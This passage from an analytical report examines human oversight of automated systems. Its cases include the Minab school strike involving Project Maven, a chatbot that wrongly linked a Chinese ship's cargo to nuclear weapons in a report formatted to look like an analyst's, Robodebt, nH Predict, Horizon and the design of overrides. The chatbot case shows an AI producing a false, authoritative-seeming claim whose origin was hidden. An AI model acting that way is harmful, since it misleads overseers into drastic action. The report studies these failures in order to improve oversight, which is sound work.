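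Commanders also had an optional procedure for finding out, called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the first day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether Centcom used this process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

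### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon used to employ more people who might have spotted the school. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation teams. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut them by roughly 90%, from about 200 people to fewer than 20.

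Reports differ on how many people were left on the team at Centcom. Bloomberg reports that it shrank from ten people to one, and a US official also told NPR (2026) that only one remained. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, says the team was at a third of its former strength, with the heaviest losses among planners and the staff in strike cells who warn that conditions around a target have changed. These figures may describe different times, since one person plus two or three refilled posts would be about a third of ten.

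The officials involved in the inquiry said that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. They attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. If they are right, restoring the other nine posts alone would not have been enough. The review had become routine but was never mandatory, so planners would still have had to ask for it.

The officials do not know whether a review would have raised questions about the school. If the team had, say, five 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, one person could spend 3.6 minutes on each, and ten people sharing the list could spend 36. Half an hour is enough to compare the label with recent satellite pictures and search for the place online. Even a few minutes might have been enough here, because the pitch and the separate entrance were visible from above. But a team short of time might have started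 with targets in crowded districts and left the naval sites until last.

Cuts can also affect the people who remain. Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) points out that Hegseth publicly dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" while weakening civilian protection, and argues that such signals shape what lawyers, analysts and commanders think their superiors expect. This argument is plausible and resembles Talbert's about command climate, but nobody has yet shown that anyone who handled the Minab target kept a doubt to himself for this reason.

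### The UN finding and the unreleased Pentagon report

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as the Hindustan Times reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the finding is not binding. Legal scholars are still examining the question. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) published the first part of an analysis, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, on 17 November.

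The Pentagon's report could settle much of the dispute about who knew what. When Hegseth announced the investigation in March, he promised that "we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Cooper chose an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead the investigation. It went to Centcom for review in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months.

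In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, so the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to describe the work as unfinished. Congress was still negotiating the bill's final text at the time.

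### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The case of the Chinese ship rests on a single CNN report with four anonymous sources, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026). The incident took place in the spring, during the war with Iran.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had some intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret government intercepts and wrongly identified the material on board as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

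The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Outsiders can't judge either claim well because, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst used. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry that would also have confused a person. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's requests for comment.

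### Why officials caught one error and missed the other

In both cases, somebody in the US government had the information that could have corrected the mistake. For the school, it was in the 2019 remark and probably the old imagery. For the ship, it was in the intelligence about the manifest, and the analyst also knew that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion. The people who had to carry out the operations presumably saw none of this. A crew that launches a Tomahawk at a distant building works from coordinates, and a boarding party cannot inspect the cargo before boarding.

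The published accounts do not explain why officials examined the ship report when they did, but the nature of the operation probably helped. Boarding a Chinese ship to look for nuclear components would be extraordinary, and it required a single decision that senior people had reason to worry about. A Revolutionary Guard naval facility, by contrast, was the sort of target planners expected in a war with Iran, and it was one of more than a thousand. People are more likely to check a claim that surprises them, and an outdated record usually looks ordinary.

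The ship report was also easier to question because it was recent, it made a definite claim, and the analyst who circulated it could explain its source. The label on the school was at least ten years old, and whoever first entered it may have left the job long ago. Nothing new had appeared to prompt anyone to ask about it.

This is only weak evidence that human oversight works. The report circulated through the military and set an operation in motion before anyone examined its source, and there is no sign that a routine check exposed it. We also don't know how many less dramatic errors have gone unnoticed. If the chatbot had identified the cargo as ordinary spare parts for an Iranian warehouse, probably no one would have asked the analyst how he knew.

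### How an AI output comes to look like a colleague's judgment

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and whether AI produced it. The ship report lost its provenance in stages. The chatbot first merged several sources into one conclusion, so a reader could no longer tell which source supported the claim about nuclear components. Formatting the result as a standard report then removed the remaining signs that it had come from a chatbot. Officers are used to trusting such reports because the format normally means an analyst has weighed the evidence, but software can reproduce the format without anyone having done so.

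The loss matters most for rare and alarming claims. Suppose 1% of the ships an agency examines carry nuclear components, and a careful analyst and a chatbot would each detect 80% of those ships. The analyst wrongly reports components on 1% of the other ships, and the chatbot does so on 10%. A report of components from the analyst is then true about 45% of the time, because 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.45. One from the chatbot is true about 7% of the time, because 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 0.07. A commander who mistakes the chatbot's report for the analyst's would think it about six times as likely to be true as it is.

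Once commanders learn that some reports come from chatbots, they also trust good analysts too little. If analysts and chatbots each do half of the examinations and their reports look identical, an accusation is true about 13% of the time. A commander who knows this would reasonably give an analyst's accusation a 13% chance of being true, when the actual chance is 45%. A reliable label showing which reports came from AI would prevent both mistakes.

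Even news coverage can leave out the chatbot's role. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) states that an analyst misidentified the material. That is fair, since the analyst was responsible for the report, but a reader who saw only that sentence would imagine a person studying the evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion.

The Minab record seems to have lost a different part of its provenance, its age. In an interview with Democracy Now!, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described Maven's display as a map with white dots that show details such as what is at a place and whether it is friend or foe. On such a display, an old guess can look as certain as a fresh observation. If CNN's sources are right, warnings about the record's age did exist, but a reviewer who saw only the resulting target would still have had little idea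 how weak the evidence was. Several colleagues had also approved the target by then, which made the label look better supported even though none of them had added evidence.

Experts cited in the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said that government agencies use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know what checks it went through.

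### Would the same errors have happened without AI?

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the Minab strike on how the Pentagon chooses targets. She compares it with earlier American attacks on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people in Kabul in 2021. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The technology historian Kevin Baker, whom techyes quotes, wrote, "A chatbot did not kill those children." He blamed both the people who had failed to update a database and those who had built such a fast system around it.

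Both of the 2026 cases have close precedents from before modern AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the military and intelligence databases still had its old address, so the checks against protected sites failed. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals.

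The argument that AI mattered is stronger for the ship. Human analysts also misjudge cargoes, but this analyst apparently used the chatbot both to interpret the evidence and to write it up. In an older process, a specialist in nuclear materials might have interpreted the evidence and an editor might have read the report, and either could have questioned the conclusion. Using AI for both tasks introduced an error and may also have removed the people most likely to notice it. A rule requiring a second person to read the original intelligence might have prevented the incident without banning the chatbot, so the failure was partly one of supervision.

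Bad data and missing staff explain most of what is known about the Minab strike. The building was mislabeled before Project Maven began in 2017, and people reviewed it repeatedly without correcting the label. Commanders in a hurry could have approved the strike from a paper list. However, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. Without Maven, planners would probably have had a shorter target list for the first day, though the Guard's navy was important enough that the site might still have been on it.

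The strongest evidence that AI changed the staff's behaviour is the officials' statement that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Nobody has published which checks those people skipped, or whether the White House's schedule would have left time for those checks if they had trusted the software less, so it is unclear how much this expectation mattered.

The answer affects what the military should fix. Connecting the databases and rehiring the civilian-harm teams would help either way. But if staff had stopped checking because they trusted the software, better data could increase that trust and make them even less likely to find the remaining errors. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught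 some anomalies. Staff now have a much better reason to expect Maven to flag a stale record, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many such records the tool misses.

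## What happens when they see the error but lack the authority to stop it?

Most of the people who handled the Minab target had no clear sign that the record was wrong. In several civilian institutions, staff did see an error and said so, but the system kept running. These cases are also better documented, because judges and public inquiries have forced organisations to hand over emails and contracts that an army would normally keep secret.

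Only some of the software involved was AI.

| System | What it does or did | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Calculated welfare debts from yearly income | Data matching and simple arithmetic |
| nH Predict (United States) | Predicts how much care a patient will need | A model that uses data on past patients |
| Hospital alerts | Warn of a dangerous drug or a possible infection | Mostly fixed rules, with some machine learning |
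| Horizon (United Kingdom) | Kept the accounts of post office branches | Ordinary accounting software |

A clerk who can't stop a wrong output is in much the same position whether it came from a formula that divides by 26 or a very different system, such as a model that ranks targets. What these cases show about authority, penalties and complaints should therefore carry over to AI. Staff who work with AI would probably find it even harder to win the argument, because an analyst who doubts a model's output usually can't show where the model went wrong, whereas anyone could show with simple arithmetic that a Robodebt was false.

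### How Robodebt created debts that nobody owed

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the system matched tax office data with welfare records and used averaging to identify overpayments automatically.

Averaging people's income caused the false debts. Their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme spread the yearly total evenly, as if they earned the same amount every fortnight.

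Suppose that a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

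so she seems to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The scheme would claim A$5,850 from her, and she owes nothing. The calculation works for people with steady earnings, but people who need benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have unsteady ones.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask an employer for payslips when the records did not match. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from six years earlier. Removing the officers' work made it cheap to pursue people in large numbers. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people.

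The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted Holmes's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

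### Warnings that reached the top

Officials warned about the robodebt scheme before it began. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, writes that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about an untested proposal. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 still said that it needed no new legislation.

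Staff who dealt with the debts then saw the results. In February 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, explaining what was going wrong. The government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Macdonald adds that other public servants, who gave evidence anonymously, felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service.

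Holmes was especially critical of the lawyers. She found that the legal teams of both departments were "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). In September 2017 one of them sought advice to justify the averaging that the scheme was already using. Seeking a justification, rather than asking whether a practice is lawful, makes an unwelcome answer less likely. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz nevertheless wrote a draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

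People could also appeal to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the tribunal's first tier ruled against averaging many times. But the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and when the department lost, it could avoid a public ruling from the second tier by not appealing. People who won therefore got their own money back, but the formula stayed in place.

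A blocked chain of command explains only part of this. Taylor's warning reached the head of the department, and the lawyers' doubts reached senior officials before the scheme existed. Their superiors had the authority to stop it, but they had also promised the budget savings that depended on it. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and acknowledged that existing checks should have stopped the scheme long before a court found it unlawful. Each of those checks could produce a warning or correct a single debt, but none required anyone to suspend the scheme until the legal question was answered.

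### A target of 1%

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, a version of the US public health insurance for older people, and decide how long to pay for a patient's care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth has used naviHealth for this work since 2019 and bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, among other things. It draws on records of about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

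Families sued in November 2023. According to the newsletter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. The families' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated.

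A 1% target leaves almost no room for judgment. On a predicted stay of 20 days, it allows a difference of less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a coordinator with 25 such patients could add five days in total. If she gave all five to one very sick patient, she could extend another patient's stay only by sending someone else home early.

An insurer can have reasonable grounds for monitoring how long patients stay in nursing facilities. Medicare covers a stay only while the patient needs daily skilled care, some patients could safely go home sooner, and a manager with hundreds of coordinators will want them to treat similar patients alike. But patients recover at different speeds, and it's hard to believe any model can predict recovery to within a few hours. Staff could meet a target that tight only by fitting the stays to the predictions.

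The target would also hide the model's errors. If a patient needs 30 days but leaves after the predicted 20, the prediction looks correct in the data. Someone who later compared predicted and actual stays would find them nearly identical and might conclude that staff had no reason to depart from the software. A new version trained on this data would learn to predict the same short stays.

UnitedHealth fully denies the allegation about the target and discipline, most recently in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Much of the public evidence for it comes from one news outlet, STAT. According to Brown (2023), STAT reviewed internal documents in which staff were told they could lose their jobs for missing the target. An earlier article by STAT (2023) describes employees who complained in 2021 that their superiors were rejecting their attempts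 to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, including for some patients who still needed daily infusions for infections.

### What the doctors decide and what the coordinators decide

UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors make every denial. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but not deny it. Coordinators who can't tell whether care is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. The physicians apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, according to the company, do not rely on the nH Predict tool. In 2023, a company spokesman told CBS News, for *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, that the tool is a guide to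 the help a patient may need.

Formally, a coordinator who thinks a prediction is too short can approve more days, so she has more power than the analyst in the warehouse case had. If the alleged target existed, she still had this power but risked her career by using it.

Both sides' accounts could be true. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review but make the final choice themselves. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or sends the case to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could therefore refer a patient around the predicted day, and a physician could then deny coverage without looking at the software. The physician would have made the decision, but the algorithm would have influenced which patients he considered and when.

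UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny anything. But the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, calls documents about the coordinators "directly relevant" and requires the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined them, back to November 2017. The company had warned that informal reprimands might not appear in personnel files, so the records may not reveal any target that managers enforced that way.

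The order also requires documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what the company's internal AI Review Board said about it. It does not require the source code or the underlying data, so the families will have a harder time testing the predictions.

### What successful appeals show

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The families also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, appeals show that about 18 in every 10,000 denials were wrong and leave nearly all the rest untested. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials is probably below 90%.

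*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), from the health department's inspector general, gives better figures for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility in the first place. According to PALTmed's (2026) summary, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. Out of 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. About 98 denials stood because nobody appealed. If even a fifth of those were mistaken, the appeals process missed about as many errors as it corrected.

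naviHealth handled half of all the requests. The American Hospital Association reports that it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors, and that insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. This is not evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using it for admission reviews in May 2023. If that's right, high reversal rates can occur without the algorithm, and removing it would not by itself repair the process. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends in better records, in which case the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision with what he had.

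The court order mentions a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the insurer began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the software, so it's unclear from the increase how much each contributed.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 the district judge dismissed most of the families' claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern the contract, in which the insurer promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In August 2026 UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to rates that a regulator has approved (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court allowed the amendment on 1 September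 and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The case is still a proposed class action. In May, the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify the class and about 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Elkins has since invited proposals to extend other deadlines, so both dates may move.

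### When a nurse thinks an alert is wrong

A nurse who doubts an automated warning can usually examine the patient again, call a doctor and record her reasons. Whether she may override the warning on her own depends on the hospital and the type of alert.

National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in a patient's interest. Of that group, 17% could override the prompt, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the one-quarter figure may be too high. The breakdown of who could override is more informative, though it covers only about 250 people.

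Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2023) includes such a case, described by Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California. An alert indicated that her patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought that his leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count behind the alert, but she drew his blood as the protocol required. She could have departed from the protocol with a doctor's approval, but she could have faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

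It was easier for her to spend a few minutes following the alert than to find a doctor, persuade him and accept the risk of a mistake. The burden of an unnecessary test also falls mainly on the patient.

The rule may still be a good one. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found that only 12% of the patients whom one common model flagged had sepsis. A nurse who doubts such an alert will usually be right. But testing everyone is worthwhile when 0.12 × *L* is greater than 0.88 × *c*, where *L* is the harm of missing a case and *c* the harm of a needless test. That holds whenever missing sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, and it surely is for most patients. The difficulty is with a patient like Beebe's, whose nurse knows something that lowers his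 chance of sepsis well below 12%. (The model also missed two thirds of the patients who did have sepsis, so a nurse who waited for an alert would be making a worse mistake.)

Doctors who can dismiss a warning with one click, by contrast, often do so. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial, so a high override rate is not necessarily bad.

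In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia to either usual practice or an alert that was difficult to override. The alert warned against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the strict alerts, compared with 14% of the occasions in the usual-practice group. But the strict alert also hindered justified overrides, and the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

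That trial studied people who prescribe drugs. No similar trial seems to have compared nurses who are allowed to override an alert alone with nurses who need permission, so nobody knows how many patients the permission requirement protects or harms.

### Horizon and the missing money

Sub-postmasters run post office branches in Britain as self-employed contractors. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Its cases and those brought by other prosecutors led to more than 900 convictions.

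The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as their fault unless they could show otherwise. Sub-postmasters could see their branch figures, but Fujitsu held the detailed logs that might have revealed a software fault. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls totalling about £25,000. The Post Office sued him in 2006. He could not afford a lawyer, lost, and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

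Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall. At the end of each accounting period, sub-postmasters had to put in the missing money or accept it as a debt to be settled later before the branch could trade normally. To challenge the figure, they had to telephone the Post Office, which could still treat the balance they had accepted as an admission. Some confirmed figures they believed were wrong, declaring cash they did not have so they could open the next morning, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

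The law made it harder still to challenge the software. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A defendant could rebut the presumption, but the organisation that accused him held the evidence he needed. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for fuller records before her trial in 2010, and she was sent to prison while pregnant.

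A presumption of this kind is mistaken because a system can be nearly always right while many of the accusations based on it are wrong. Suppose that sub-postmasters steal money in 50 of 10,000 branches in a given year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in 0.5% of branches, which is another 50. Leaving honest mistakes aside, half of the sub-postmasters with shortfalls would be innocent, even though the software was right in 99.5% of branches.

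Alan Bates and 554 other claimants brought a case to the High Court, where the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

For years, sub-postmasters had to take their complaints to the Post Office, which had strong reasons to reject them. It ran the helpline, investigated the losses, collected the money and decided whether to prosecute. Admitting a fault in one branch would have cast doubt on its other cases. Many callers also recalled being told that nobody else was having problems, which kept them from recognising a pattern. People who received Robodebt notices likewise first had to dispute the debt with the department that had raised it.

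But an owner doesn't always reject complaints. The Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 95% of their own admission denials that were appealed. They could do so easily because approving one patient's stay did not require them to change anything about the next patient's. It was harder for the Post Office to concede that Horizon invented shortfalls. Complaints to the owner may therefore work fairly well for single mistakes but badly for faults in the system itself.

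### The moral crumple zone

People like Castleton became what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones". Carmakers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their panel had misled them into thinking that a stuck-open valve was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

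The sub-postmasters fit this description well. They could not inspect or correct the software, and some went to prison for its faults. But Elish mainly describes how people misjudge responsibility after an accident. The Post Office's conduct was worse than misjudgment, because it prosecuted people and continued to defend Horizon after its own advisers had raised doubts. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

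Robodebt fits the crumple zone pattern less well. The staff who sent out the debts had little control, but the Royal Commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. The system's errors hurt welfare recipients, who did not operate it. Who gets blamed seems to depend a good deal on who runs the investigation. Blame for Robodebt went upwards partly because Holmes could compel departments to produce their emails, whereas in the Horizon cases the Post Office controlled much of the evidence for two decades.

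In the nH Predict case, nobody has shown that an employee took the blame for a wrong denial, and the families are suing the company. The alleged discipline also differs from what Elish describes, because it would have punished coordinators for departing from the output, whether or not a patient was harmed. Her concept might apply later to the physicians, because under UnitedHealth's defence each of them is personally responsible for every denial they issue. If the physicians really do judge each patient freely, they should bear that responsibility.

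A case from Tennessee shows how hard it can be to tell a scapegoat from someone who made a serious mistake. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, could not find a sedative in a computerised medicine cabinet. She used its override function, took out a paralysing drug by mistake and gave it to a patient, Charlene Murphey, who died. Vaught said that overrides were routine at the hospital at the time because of problems with its software. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and no one else at the hospital was charged. This looks like a moral crumple zone, because a hospital that relies on overrides makes such errors more likely. But Vaught could also have read the name on the vial and noticed the warning on its cap. Elish's idea explains why it was wrong to blame her alone, but it doesn't show that she was blameless.

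People who have watched a colleague go through this will also behave differently before they face it themselves. A nurse who follows a mistaken alert can point to the protocol, but if she overrides a correct one, she has to explain herself, even where the law offers her some protection. It is therefore safest for her not to use whatever power she has to override.

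## How should an override be designed so that people can use it?

Someone who is allowed to override a system and not afraid to do so can still fail because the override is too slow or does something unexpected. The best evidence on such failures comes from air defence and aviation, where investigators could often reconstruct events second by second. Most of the automation in these cases followed fixed rules, so it should have been easier to predict than current AI.

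### What happens if nobody does anything

The basic forms of override differ most in what happens when the person responsible does nothing.

| Form | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system waits | Too slow for some threats, and approval can become a habit |
| Veto within a time limit | The system acts when the time runs out | Treats a distracted or unreachable person as if they had agreed |
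| Emergency stop | The system keeps running | Somebody has to notice the problem, and stopping may be dangerous |
| Limit the operator cannot exceed | The limit stays in force | Holds even when the limit or its data is wrong |

Requiring approval suits decisions that can wait. If the commander in the warehouse case leaves his desk, the strike is delayed, and the army can probably carry it out tomorrow. If he only had a veto, the strike would go ahead without him. Robodebt worked much like a veto, because the debt stood unless the recipient disproved it. A veto makes more sense when delay is worse than a mistake, as it may be when a missile is about to land on a barracks.

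An emergency stop helps only if stopping is safe, which it usually is for a factory robot but not for an aircraft's flight controls. Some trains make stopping the default by requiring the driver to keep a handle or pedal pressed, so the train brakes if the driver collapses.

A limit can restrict the software as well as the operator. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers watched the agents and reviewed their work, but they also configured controls before giving an agent its task and planned the work with it. Twelve of them worked for the same large company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Still, controls set in advance have an advantage over an emergency stop because they don't depend on someone noticing a problem.

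### The timing condition

An override can work only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(reach) + *t*(act) < *T*

where *t*(reach) is the time it takes to reach someone with authority and *T* is the time before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to understand it, 30 to reach someone who can stop the action and 5 to carry out the order to stop. That makes 65 seconds, so he fails in a 60-second window even if everyone does their job well. If he may stop the action himself, the call disappears and the total falls to 35.

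An operator who is fast enough on average will still sometimes be too late. If his total time is roughly normally distributed, with an average of 35 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds, he will miss a 60-second window about 5% of the time. The weapon operator in the warehouse case had 40 seconds. With his own stop button and the same distribution of times, he would be too late about 37% of the time.

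Designers can also increase *T* by adding a button that holds the action for two minutes, which would give the operator time to call his superior. Delaying a justified strike would also do less harm than cancelling it. But the operator would still have to press the button within the original window, and the hold would not help against a threat that arrives in under two minutes.

### Patriot in 2003

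Crews of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, can set it to fire only if an operator authorises the engagement (semi-automatic mode) or to fire unless an operator halts it (automatic mode). An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But crews needed that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, because those engagements were too fast for step-by-step human control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that Army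 guidance had made the automatic mode the default by 2002.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one.

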